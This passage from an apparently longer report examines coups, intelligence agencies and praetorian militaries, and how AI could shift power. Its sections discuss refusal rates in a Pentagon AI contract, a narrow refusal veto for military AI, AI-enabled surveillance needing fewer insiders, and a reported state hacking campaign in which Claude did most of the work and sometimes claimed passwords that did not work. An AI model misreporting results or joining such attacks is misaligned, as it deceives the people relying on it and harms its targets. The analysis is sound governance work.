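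Courts could also become too powerful. *Law-Following AI* points out that a single district judge who could change how every government AI system interprets the law would face enormous pressure, and suggests using panels of randomly chosen judges. In a dictatorship, law-following AI could do harm by rigorously enforcing repressive laws that police officers might choose not to enforce. The same is true under a junta that has held power long enough to write its own laws.

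### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has shown more interest in AI that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the contract documents released to The Intercept contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The document, labelled P00003, is an update to OpenAI's $200 million agreement and was to extend the company's work to classified networks. A separate paper indicates that both sides agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February 2026.

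OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to the phrase. OpenAI's spokesman said that the department had proposed it in a draft, the company had rejected it and the signed contract doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked "draft". The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the department needed more time to look into it.

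On this evidence, the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. An army could want such a clause for ordinary reasons, because companies train public chatbots to avoid helping with violence, and an army can't use a model that refuses to assess bomb damage. A model could refuse very few requests and still refuse to help arrest legislators.

A refusal rate counts refusals of requests merely because they involve weapons together with refusals of requests because they are criminal. A developer who trains a model to refuse less often without separating the two may reduce both. The any-lawful-use clause at the centre of the Anthropic dispute doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify who decides what is lawful while the model is running.

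### Refusal as a veto

Anyone who can refuse a leader's orders has some power over that leader. If officers may disobey whenever they think an order is wrong, they hold a veto over elected governments, a power Finer would have called blackmail.

In 1987, Argentine courts were trying officers for murder and torture committed under the military dictatorship that had ended in 1983. At Easter, one major refused to appear before a judge and took refuge with a regiment, and Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico seized the infantry school near Buenos Aires in support. President Raúl Alfonsín ordered loyal troops to put the mutiny down, but they moved so slowly that they never arrived. Alfonsín went to talk to the rebels himself. Within two months, Congress passed a law that spared most officers from trial on the grounds that they had only followed orders.

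Although the two delays look much alike from outside, the slow helicopters in Seoul gave an elected parliament time to vote, while the slow column in Argentina let soldiers force an elected government to change the law for their benefit.

A refusal protects a constitution only if it meets three conditions. First, the order would disable institutions that can check or replace the leader, for example by closing parliament or withholding an election result. Disagreement with a policy or budget is not enough. Second, the officer only declines to act and demands nothing in return. Third, the decision goes back to a court, a legislature or the voters, who can also judge the officer's conduct.

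Cho's order to his reinforcements meets all three conditions. So does the refusal of Brazil's army and air force chiefs, although Freire Gomes's alleged threat to arrest President Bolsonaro comes close to breaking them. An arrest would have been defensible if Freire Gomes had handed Bolsonaro straight to the courts and returned to barracks. The refusal of Madagascar's CAPSAT unit to act against protesters does not meet the conditions, because it ended with the unit's own commander as president.

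Nobody can be sure at the moment of refusal which of these will follow. That is a good argument for keeping the duty to refuse narrow. It also favours refusing early and openly over quietly delaying, because an officer can later describe delay as loyalty to either side.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems, except that they have no careers or grievances of their own. Whoever writes their rules holds the veto, and copies of one model would all exercise it at once, so a mistaken refusal could leave a country without defences in a war. The list of acts that military AI refuses should therefore be short and public, and mostly cover force against the country's own institutions. A legislature should write it, and changes should require approval from several institutions, much as two-person control requires two people to approve a dangerous order. Military AI should only be able to decline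 orders, such as an order to storm a parliament. If it could also decide by itself to arrest a president, it would have the power to carry out a coup.

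## Have intelligence agencies become political powers in their own right?

Some intelligence agencies have become political powers in their own right. Their chiefs have frightened legislators, blocked policies and helped choose presidents. But the agencies themselves have seldom taken over a government, and the spy chiefs who became rulers usually had the backing of an army or a political patron. AI matters here because much of an agency's work is reading, listening and writing, which current models can already do.

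### How an agency becomes hard to control

Secret files are the best-known source of an agency's power. Its officers may not need to threaten anyone, because a minister who suspects a damaging file exists has reason to leave the agency alone. Officers also influence what leaders know, since they choose which reports to pass on, and a president usually can't check those reports against the raw intelligence.

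Some agencies raise their own money, which makes it harder for a parliament to discipline them by cutting their budgets. Many can act undetected through covert networks of informers and friendly journalists, judges or party officials. Weak oversight makes all of this easier. An agency's supervisors may not know what to ask, or may not want to know what it is doing.

### Hoover's FBI

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in May 1972, under eight presidents. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the FBI and other agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* describes how presidents used the Bureau's files. In 1964 an aide to President Lyndon Johnson asked the Bureau to search its files for information on everyone who worked in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's election opponent. When seven senators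 criticised the bombing of North Vietnam in 1967, the FBI sent the White House information on each of them. These searches could be especially damaging because nobody checked whether the old allegations in the files were true.

The FBI also volunteered political information, sometimes apparently to curry favour. House Majority Leader Hale Boggs spoke of a "fear" of the Bureau. The Church Committee concluded that all this entrenched the FBI whichever party was in power. Presidents had reason to fear the files but also benefited from them, so they had little incentive to end the arrangement.

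Attempts at supervision sometimes backfired. In 1949 President Harry Truman set up a committee to control domestic intelligence, but Hoover chaired it and apparently became more powerful as a result. In 1972 the attorney general, who was formally in charge of the FBI, said he didn't know whether it had guidelines for domestic intelligence work.

From 1956 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt groups it considered subversive. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter and a tape, which he understood as an attempt to make him kill himself. Former attorneys general told the Church Committee that they would have stopped the worst operations if they had known about them, though by then they had reason to distance themselves from the operations. The FBI ended COINTELPRO in April 1971, weeks after burglars stole files from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers.

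Hoover could also obstruct a president. In 1970 Richard Nixon approved a plan to loosen the limits on domestic surveillance and coordinate the agencies more closely. Hoover objected, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover's objection protected the protesters the agencies wanted to watch, although he was probably also protecting the FBI's independence.

Much of this power was personal to Hoover. After his death, Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term and created permanent intelligence committees. The FBI had also often served presidents rather than acting independently. The Rockefeller Commission, which investigated the CIA in 1975, likewise found that presidents had directly or indirectly ordered some of that agency's questionable activities.

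### Beria, 1953

Unlike Hoover, Lavrentiy Beria had troops. After Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Beria took charge of an enlarged interior ministry, the MVD, which combined the ordinary police, the secret police and armed divisions. He also had access to old documents that could ruin his colleagues, four of whom believed he had already used such material against them.

Beria banned torture and began to undo some of Stalin's abuses. In May he sent the other leaders reports on the party's failures in Lithuania and Ukraine, based on information from his ministry, the MVD. They accepted his proposals, and Nikita Khrushchev soon wrote a similar report on Latvia. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a study of power struggles after Stalin and Mao, argues that the leaders feared Beria was using the MVD as a private source of information with which to control the party, and that the policies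 themselves didn't worry them.

The guards at the leaders' meetings obeyed Beria, so his colleagues could not rely on them to arrest him. According to Khrushchev's account in Time's *Khrushchev*, he recruited General Kirill Moskalenko, and ten other generals and marshals then joined the plot. On 26 June officers seized Beria during a meeting in the Kremlin. They held him in a military bunker, where he couldn't contact his forces, and his former colleagues had him shot in December.

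Historians don't know whether Beria was planning to seize power. A CIA study mentions a party document that reportedly accused him of moving two interior ministry (MVD) divisions into Moscow for a coup, a move the army then countered. But that account came from the side that won, and Beria denied it. His colleagues may have acted because he was capable of a coup rather than because he had begun one. Either way, the secret police lost once the army sided with his colleagues.

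### South Korea, 1979

Officers around General Park Chung-hee founded the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) in June 1961, a month after his coup. Its first director, Kim Jong-pil, used it to build a political party for Park, and it raised some of the party's money by manipulating the Seoul stock market. In 1973 its agents kidnapped the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung from a hotel in Tokyo.

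On 26 October 1979 the agency's director, Kim Jae-gyu, shot Park and the head of the presidential guard at a dinner in a KCIA safe house. He had invited the army's chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, to a building nearby, apparently hoping to win his support. Kim left with Jeong without admitting what he had done, and they drove to army headquarters instead of the KCIA's. Soldiers arrested Kim within hours, after Park's chief secretary identified him as the shooter. Kim later said he had acted to restore democracy, though he had also been losing influence to the head of the guard. The authorities hanged Kim in May 1980.

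Major General Chun Doo-hwan gained the most from Park's death. He headed the Defense Security Command, the army's counterintelligence arm, and led the investigation into the death, which gave him authority over the disgraced KCIA. In December 1979 he had Jeong arrested while officers from a secret fraternity brought their troops into Seoul to support him. He took over the KCIA in April 1980 and became president that September.

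### Algeria's DRS

General Mohamed Mediène ran Algeria's Department of Intelligence and Security, the DRS, from 1990 to 2015. Few Algerians knew what he looked like. In January 1992 the country's generals cancelled an election that Islamists were winning and forced the president out. During the civil war that followed, the DRS infiltrated armed groups, political parties and the press. Many observers thought Mediène was one of the few men who decided who could be president, though much of the evidence for this comes from exiles and rivals.

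Mohamed Mediène, who headed Algeria's intelligence service, the DRS, could weaken a president. From 2010 his investigators pursued corruption at Sonatrach, the state oil company, and their inquiries damaged allies of President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. But the army's chief of staff, Ahmed Gaïd Salah, sided with Bouteflika, and from 2013 the two men moved important DRS units under the army's command. Bouteflika retired Mediène in September 2015 and dissolved the DRS in early 2016, replacing it with a service attached to the presidency.

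In 2019, during mass protests, Gaïd Salah forced Bouteflika to resign as well. Mediène went to prison that year for plotting against the army and the state, but a military court acquitted him in 2021.

### Russia's former KGB officers

Russia is the strongest case of a country whose rulers came from an intelligence service. Vladimir Putin served in the KGB from 1975 to 1991 and became director of its main domestic successor, the FSB, in 1998. In 1999, while the prosecutor general was investigating corruption in the Kremlin, Russian state television showed a video of a man resembling him in bed with two women. Putin publicly supported the claim that the video was genuine. President Boris Yeltsin made Putin prime minister that August and handed him the presidency at the end of the year.

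Putin then promoted many former colleagues. The sociologists Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White estimated that people with military or security backgrounds made up about a quarter of Russia's elite by 2002, compared with 4% under Gorbachev. Other researchers think such figures are too high. The estimates also count soldiers and police officers, so they don't measure the FSB's influence alone.

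Putin came to power without an FSB coup against Yeltsin. Yeltsin and his circle chose him as successor, a war in Chechnya made him popular, and voters elected him in March 2000. He has since appeared to control the intelligence agencies more than they control him. In February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he scolded the head of foreign intelligence on television until the man gave the answer he wanted.

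### Why agencies seldom rule

Files, informers and control of information help an intelligence agency obstruct other political actors or bargain with them, but they don't enable it to hold a capital against an army. They also don't give it a public claim to govern. A general can at least pose as the nation's protector, which is harder for a secret service that has spent years hiding what it does.

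There are exceptions, but most involve intelligence chiefs who had also gained another source of power. Manuel Noriega ran Panama's military intelligence from 1970 and became the country's ruler in 1983, when he took command of the National Guard. Yuri Andropov led the KGB for fifteen years before he became Soviet leader in 1982, but the party chose him. Chun's service came closest to seizing power itself, but it was part of the army. Pakistan's ISI and Egypt's military intelligence are also part of the military.

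An agency is therefore more likely to be a kingmaker than a king. In Finer's terms, its usual methods are influence and blackmail.

### Glennon's "double government"

Security officials may also hold power without any conspiracy. In *National Security and Double Government*, the law professor Michael Glennon (2014) asks why President Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's security policies after campaigning against them. He bases his answer on the journalist Walter Bagehot's 1867 account of the British constitution. Bagehot thought that Britain had "dignified" institutions, such as the monarchy, which impressed the public, and "efficient" ones, such as the cabinet, which governed.

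In Glennon's version, the president, Congress and the courts have become the dignified part of American government in security matters, while several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and police officials make most of the important decisions. He calls these officials Trumanites, after President Truman, who created much of the system in the late 1940s. Elected leaders depend on them partly because there are so few political appointees. In 2004, only 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees of the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees.

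The theory rests on incentives. If officials exaggerate a threat, taxpayers bear the cost and the officials get larger budgets. If they underestimate one and an attack follows, they take the blame. They therefore have good reasons to overstate dangers and few reasons to end a programme. Secrecy keeps outside experts from correcting them, and officials who want to be taken seriously avoid unusual opinions. Glennon denies that the officials plotted to take control.

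Critics accept much of Glennon's theory but think he underestimates presidents. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the theory only partly correct in *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, and points out that the White House led policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Lawfare, discussing a history of the National Security Council staff, says that nearly every president who promised change ended up keeping or tightening White House control of security policy. Glennon counts some of those staff as Trumanites, so he and his critics partly disagree about whether the staff serve the president or manage him.

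The political scientist Clifford Bob, in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, finds it hard to tell who belongs to which camp. Bush's senior officials, for example, pushed CIA analysts to support the case for war in Iraq. The distinction matters because a stronger president might help if unelected officials are too strong, but would make matters worse if presidents already have too much power.

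Glennon's theory is also hard to test because it can explain both the network's victories and its defeats. Bob reports him as arguing that occasional defeats help the network by preserving the illusion of elected control. Events in 2025 also count against the theory's stronger claims, because the president prevailed over senior intelligence officials. President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and his intelligence director removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after its analysts contradicted the White House on Venezuela. Her office accused the two leaders of politicising intelligence.

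### Autonomy and the "deep state"

Bernstein and Rodriguez (2021) write in *Are Phantoms Real* that "deep state" meant hidden military control of a civilian government before Trump applied it to the American administration. The term became famous in Turkey. In 1996, a car crash near the town of Susurluk killed a senior police officer and a wanted ultranationalist gunman who was carrying official papers, while a member of parliament survived. The crash was evidence that people in the state were working with criminals.

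The idea was also easy to abuse. From 2007, Turkish prosecutors accused hundreds of officers, journalists and others of belonging to a secret network called Ergenekon. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2016 because nobody had proved that the organisation existed.

Scholars sometimes use "deep" in a much milder sense. Law & Liberty's *How Deep Is Your State?* discusses a definition under which a state becomes deeper whenever officials' duties take precedence over a leader's wishes. By that standard, the deep state includes a tax inspector who refuses to audit the president's enemies, a refusal most people would support.

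COINTELPRO is a documented case of an agency acting autonomously because there are files, named officials and sworn testimony that supervisors did not know what was going on. A claim that agencies plotted together to overthrow a president also needs evidence that they coordinated. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found seventeen significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the Bureau to open its investigation of the campaign. Attorney General William Barr disagreed that the FBI had enough grounds to open it. The errors were serious, but they don't establish that there was such a plot.

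### What AI changes

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 citizens, in addition to its informers. Much of what they collected was never useful to them because a person had to read it first.

Suppose an agency taps 10,000 phones and records an hour of conversation a day on each. If one person can listen to six hours a day, the agency needs about 1,670 listeners. If AI transcribes everything and passes 1% of it to people, it needs only 17.

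The smaller staff also makes abuse easier to hide. As an invented example, if each listener has a 0.1% chance a year of exposing the operation, the chance that at least one does so is about 81% with 1,670 listeners (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁷⁰) and under 2% with 17. The Church Committee found that many abusive programmes ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

Each remaining insider may have access to much more information, which would partly offset this. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a vast number of NSA files in 2013. But an agency could use AI to watch its staff for this kind of copying.

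AI could also affect what leaders know. If a president reads summaries from a model that the agency controls, a few people could slant every briefing by changing the model's instructions. Beria, by contrast, had to send his colleagues reports that they could recognise as his. But a president with an independent model and access to the underlying reports would depend less on the agency's account.

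AI would let agencies run influence operations with fewer writers. FBI staff had to write the bureau's letter to King themselves, whereas a model could write a different message to every legislator, using what the agency knows about each. Whether such tailoring works is less clear. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with AI could change political opinions but that personalising the arguments added little. They did not test blackmail, which depends more on having a damaging secret than on writing well.

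None of this gives agencies the troops or the public legitimacy they lack.

### What agencies already use

Agencies reveal little about their AI, but some uses are public. By May 2024 thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public and commercially available information. Microsoft had also made GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, available to American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built chatbots that imitate foreign leaders, to help analysts predict how those leaders might behave. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, was by then circulating some reports that AI had produced without human involvement. The NSA also uses Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model.

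Other countries are doing similar work. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. The New York Times reported in 2023 that China's Ministry of State Security had sought a system that would instantly produce dossiers on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district.

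The best public evidence on cyber operations comes from a company, Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Most of the attacks failed, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

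All these known uses target foreigners or people under occupation. They show that an agency can do more with fewer staff, but not that any agency has used AI to gain power over its own government.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On 4 October 2026 Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The name reflects Trump's attempt to rename AI "super intelligence". The task force has no troops. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It will also consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

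Other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Ferguson and Clayton lead the group jointly. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The appointment gives an intelligence official a central role in civilian AI policy. It could help the agencies learn about powerful models early and influence who else gets them. But the director coordinates the agencies rather than running their operations, and Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, not a career intelligence officer. Since the task force answers to the White House, it probably strengthens the president more than it does the CIA or the NSA. That makes it more relevant to the risk of a self-coup than of an agency acting alone.

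### Rivals, courts and legislatures

Rival forces have been the most effective check on intelligence agencies in a crisis. Armies stopped Beria and Kim Jae-gyu, and helped Bouteflika break the DRS. But a rival may take the agency's place, as Chun did. Rivals can also cooperate against everyone else. In 1970, the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the military's intelligence agency all signed the surveillance plan that Hoover resisted.

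Courts work more slowly and depend on what agencies tell them. America's secret surveillance court approved more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11, although its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications changed substantially during review. In 2009 the court discovered that the NSA had misdescribed how it was searching Americans' phone records. The phone-records programme was still running when Snowden revealed it. An appeals court ruled it unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

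Legislatures can cut intelligence agencies' budgets, change laws and question officials under oath, but the agencies may resist. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners, and the CIA's director apologised.

AI could help these overseers if they have their own models and technical staff. A committee can't read a million surveillance requests, but it could have a model check them for searches on politicians, judges and journalists. This would work only if the records were complete and the agency couldn't alter them. Legislators would also need a copy of the records that the agency doesn't control, because when only 17 people listen to the calls, legislators can't count on one of those people to come forward.

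## How do Egypt's, Pakistan's, Myanmar's and Thailand's militaries hold power and use AI?

Armies have ruled Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar and Thailand, or decided who could, for much of the past seventy years. No public evidence so far shows that AI helped any of these armies take power. All four states monitor phones or internet traffic, mostly with foreign equipment, and some of their cameras can recognise faces. But the generals depend far more on the laws they have shaped and on soldiers who still obey them.

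### Armies that rule and armies that veto

Scholars call such armies praetorian, after the guards who installed and murdered Roman emperors. A praetorian army rules, or decides who may rule and on what terms. *Soldiers in Politics* (1977), by the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, sorts these armies by how much they govern. Moderators leave civilians in office but veto decisions they dislike, guardians govern for a few years to restore the old order, and rulers stay on and try to remake the country. Pakistan's and Thailand's armies now behave mostly like moderators, though both have governed directly. In Egypt and Myanmar, the president is a former army commander.

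Much of what people call AI surveillance is older technology, such as phone tapping, spyware and deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it crosses a network. These can all work without AI. Face recognition and software that picks out suspicious movement in video do use AI. Governments also announce systems they never finish.

### Egypt

Officers have ruled Egypt almost continuously since 1952. During the mass protests of February 2011, the generals eased out President Hosni Mubarak, a former air force commander, and governed until Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won an election in June 2012. Two months later, Morsi made the head of military intelligence, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, his defence minister.

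In June 2013 enormous crowds demanded that Morsi resign. Sisi gave him 48 hours to satisfy them and removed him on 3 July. The removal fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, though Egyptian officials deny that it was one. Six weeks later the security forces cleared a protest camp at Cairo's Rabaa Square and killed at least 817 people, according to Human Rights Watch.

Sisi left the army in 2014 to run for president and has won three elections without a serious opponent. Constitutional changes in 2019 allow him to stay until 2030. They also make the army responsible for protecting the constitution and democracy, which would give a future general a legal argument for removing a civilian president. The generals' council must approve any new defence minister, and the military budget appears in the state's accounts as a single figure.

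The army has its own sources of income too. Its agencies build roads and housing, make cement and pasta, and sell petrol and bottled water. Sisi said in 2016 that these businesses made up 1.5 to 2% of the economy, while some critics put the share at 40% or more. Outsiders can't verify the share because the army doesn't publish full accounts. In *Owners of the Republic* (2019), Yezid Sayigh found that many of the businesses were inefficient and depended on privileges such as no-bid contracts.

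Egypt has three main intelligence services. Military Intelligence belongs to the armed forces, the General Intelligence Service (GIS) reports to the president, and the Interior Ministry's National Security Agency does much of the political policing. The GIS also helps run politics. The Egyptian news site Mada Masr reported that officials assembled a pro-Sisi list for the 2015 parliamentary election at GIS headquarters, and that a company owned by the GIS later bought a large media group. President Sisi put his own office manager, Abbas Kamel, in charge of the service in 2018 and replaced him in 2024. Because Sisi has run one of these services himself and picks the heads of the others, he is much harder to frighten with a secret file than the American politicians who feared J. Edgar Hoover.

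The best-documented Egyptian systems are ordinary surveillance tools. In 2014, Military Intelligence bought an internet monitoring system called Cerebro from the French company Nexa, according to the investigative site Disclose. In 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had repeatedly tried to put Predator spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who had announced he would run against Sisi. Some of the attacks came through equipment made by the Canadian company Sandvine, and Citizen Lab attributed them to the Egyptian government with high confidence. Eltantawy never got onto the ballot, and his campaign complained that officials had stopped supporters from registering their endorsements, which officials could do without spyware.

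In 2019 the American company Honeywell agreed to equip Egypt's new administrative capital, about 45 kilometres east of Cairo, with an AI surveillance network. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2023 that the network had more than 6,000 cameras. Honeywell said its software would monitor crowds, spot suspicious people and raise alarms automatically. The army owns 51% of the company building the city, so it partly owns the land under parliament and the ministries. There is good evidence that companies sold and installed this technology, but little that anyone has used its AI against political opponents. The city's distance from central Cairo may protect the government more than the surveillance does, because a crowd in Tahrir Square can no longer surround the ministries.

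### Pakistan

Pakistan's army seized power under Ayub Khan in 1958, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq in 1977 and Pervez Musharraf in 1999. It now exercises power through civilian governments. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) dates this "hybrid" system to 2018, when Imran Khan became prime minister with the generals' support. Khan later fell out with them and lost a confidence vote in April 2022. His supporters attacked military buildings after his arrest in May 2023, and he has been in prison since that August. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif leads the coalition government, but the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, is widely seen as more powerful.

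The 27th amendment to the constitution wrote much of this power into law in November 2025. It went from cabinet approval to the president's signature in five days. The amendment created the post of chief of defence forces, which always goes to the head of the army, and placed him above the heads of the navy and air force. According to Chatham House, parliament can remove a prime minister by a simple majority but needs two-thirds to remove the chief of defence forces. Munir's term now runs to 2030, so he will be in office for the general election due in 2029. Five-star officers, of whom Munir is the only one, have immunity from prosecution for life. They also keep their rank, uniform and privileges for life, according to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025).

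The amendment also set up a constitutional court that can override the Supreme Court, and politicians have a large say in choosing its judges. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. The government said the military changes would modernise the command structure. That aim is plausible, since many countries have a joint commander, but it doesn't explain why the commander needs lifelong immunity.

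In August 2026 parliament set out the details in the Defence Forces Act, which gives Munir operational command of all three services. He can also dismiss or retire personnel, refuse their resignations and lower an individual's retirement age, though not for the service chiefs and others appointed separately under the constitution, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026* (2026). When opposition members complained that they hadn't received copies of the bill, the law minister told them it was on their tablets and that they should "learn to make use of technology". They walked out, and the bill passed without them.

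These powers are useful for coup-proofing, because a chief who can retire any ambitious general has less to fear from the rest of the army. They don't amount to a coup, since parliament voted for them and the prime minister kept his job. The ruling parties had their own reasons to agree. President Asif Ali Zardari received lifelong immunity, and Chatham House mentions reports that the army guaranteed the government's survival in return.

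Munir's arrangement may last longer than military rule did. Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, contrasts him with Ayub, Zia and Musharraf, who pushed civilian institutions aside. Munir has taken a privileged place inside those institutions, so Pakistan has avoided the isolation that followed earlier coups. He has a civilian front without having had to stage a coup, whereas the soldiers Finer described retired behind one after they had intervened.

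The Pakistani army's economic influence has grown alongside its legal powers. The Fauji Foundation, a conglomerate set up for the welfare of former soldiers, sells fertiliser, cement, electricity and breakfast cereal. In 2023, military leaders designed and launched the Special Investment Facilitation Council, a body of officers and civilians that works almost like a second investment ministry, according to the business magazine Profit. The International Monetary Fund has asked for the council's decisions to be more transparent, the newspaper Dawn reported in November 2025.

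### The ISI

Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) has a reputation as a state within the state. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that no specific law governs the ISI and no formal process oversees it. The ISI has often influenced government policy and has repressed critics of the army's leaders. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that officers had used the ISI to give money to politicians before the 1990 election, to keep Benazir Bhutto out of power. In March 2024 six judges of the Islamabad High Court accused ISI officers of intimidating them, abducting a relative and secretly filming inside a judge's home.

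The ISI can frighten judges and politicians, but it is still part of the army and depends on the army chief's goodwill. A three-star general runs it, and officers fill its board and core staff. Munir headed it in 2018 and 2019. The present director, Asim Malik, has also been the government's national security adviser since April 2025, which gives an intelligence officer a formal role in civilian policy. After a former director, Faiz Hameed, fell out of favour, a court martial sentenced him in December 2025 to fourteen years in prison for offences that included political activity.

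### Phones, firewalls and faces in Pakistan

Pakistan monitors phones and the internet with two systems, and neither depends on AI. The Lawful Intercept Management System lets the armed forces and the ISI listen to calls, read text messages and locate phones. An operator enters a phone number, and the system returns that person's communications. The second system is a national firewall that blocks websites and virtual private networks. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traced the interception equipment to Utimaco, a German company, and Datafusion, an Emirati one. Sandvine supplied the original firewall in 2018, and China's Geedge Networks replaced it in 2023.

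The interception system can follow at least 4 million phones at once. If each phone carried ten minutes of calls a day, listening to them all would take about 667,000 hours, or 111,000 people listening for six hours each. One outside estimate puts the ISI's entire staff at around 25,000. The agency must therefore choose a small number of targets or use software to sort the calls. EUAA cites reports that the ISI is moving from human informers towards "data-driven monitoring", but the source is an Indian newspaper and the phrase is vague. Nobody has shown that the ISI uses AI to transcribe calls at this scale.

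The clearest use of AI is in the Pakistani police's "Safe City" camera networks, many built with the Chinese company Huawei. Islamabad's police credit their SkyEye system, which includes face recognition, with about 2,700 arrests since 2023, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Pakistan* (2026). The Punjab police's Face Trace system compares a face with 16 million driving licence records and about 3.4 million other records.

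A database this size produces many wrong matches. If the software confused two different people only once in a million comparisons, comparing one photograph with 19.4 million records would still give about 19 wrong names. An officer would then have to work out which of the matches, if any, was right.

Pakistan's army appears to have access to some of the country's surveillance systems. After the protests of May 2023, police used Safe City cameras and phone location data to identify demonstrators. In *Creeping Digital Authoritarianism and (In)Security in Pakistan*, Waseem reports that interviewees said the military had direct access to the footage. Military officers also told the police whom to "pick up". Some police officials said privately that this made them uneasy, but they seem to have made the arrests anyway. Waseem thinks the arrests deterred large demonstrations over the next two years,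 although prison sentences and military trials would have frightened people even without cameras.

The equipment doesn't always work. Biometric Update's *Pakistan safe city project stalls* reported that nearly a thousand of Lahore's face-recognition cameras were out of order in 2022 and that the city blamed its contractor. When Karachi's police made their first arrest by face recognition, 42 of the more than 900 cameras in that part of the city could recognise faces, according to Arab News' *In a first, police in Pakistan’s Karachi arrest suspect*.

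### Myanmar

Myanmar's army ruled almost continuously from 1962 to 2011 and wrote the 2008 constitution before it gave up direct rule. The constitution lets the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of the members of parliament and choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Amending its important clauses requires the votes of more than three-quarters of parliament, so the army's members can block any change to them. Aung San Suu Kyi's party governed under these rules from 2016 and won a landslide in November 2020.

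On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested her and other leaders and cut phone and internet connections. General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, alleged electoral fraud, but observers found none on a scale that would have changed the result. He may also have wanted to avoid retirement. Commanders had to retire at 65, and he was born on 3 July 1956, according to Xinhua's *Profile* (2026), so he had five months left. The junta soon abolished the age limit.

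Myanmar's military held elections in three phases from December 2025, after dissolving Suu Kyi's party. The party allied with the army won, and Min Aung Hlaing became president on 10 April 2026. The civil war prevented voting in 102 of the country's 330 townships. Min Aung Hlaing has promised to hold elections there in 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Myanmar’s president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026). He had to give up command of the army to become president, and the constitution gives his successor as commander the same powers he used against Suu Kyi. He now faces the guardianship dilemma as a ruler, because an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him.

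Two Myanmar army conglomerates, MEHL and MEC, own banks, mines, factories and ports. United Nations investigators concluded in 2019 that income from these businesses helped the army escape civilian control.

When Myanmar's army seized power, it took over the country's first large face-recognition system, which civilian authorities had bought to fight crime. They had switched on 335 cameras in the capital, Naypyitaw, in December 2020, under the elected government. The cameras used Huawei technology that could scan faces and number plates and alert the police to wanted people. Reuters reported in 2022 that the junta was planning similar cameras in other cities, also with Chinese equipment. It is less clear how many of those cameras recognise faces in practice.

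In the months before Myanmar's coup, officials also ordered telecoms companies to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls and read messages, according to a 2021 Reuters investigation. The Norwegian company Telenor refused to activate it, but in 2022 sold its Myanmar network to owners with close links to the military. The sale included customers' records, so Telenor's refusal gave customers only limited protection.

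Myanmar's junta began operating a new censorship system at the end of May 2024. *JFM calls for action on junta digital surveillance and censorship* (2024), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, used leaked documents to identify the supplier as Geedge, the company behind Pakistan's current firewall. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of China's "Great Firewall". In 2025 Justice For Myanmar named 13 telecoms companies that were essential to the system. The system uses deep packet inspection rather than AI, and helps the junta see who is using forbidden sites and block the tools that people use to hide.

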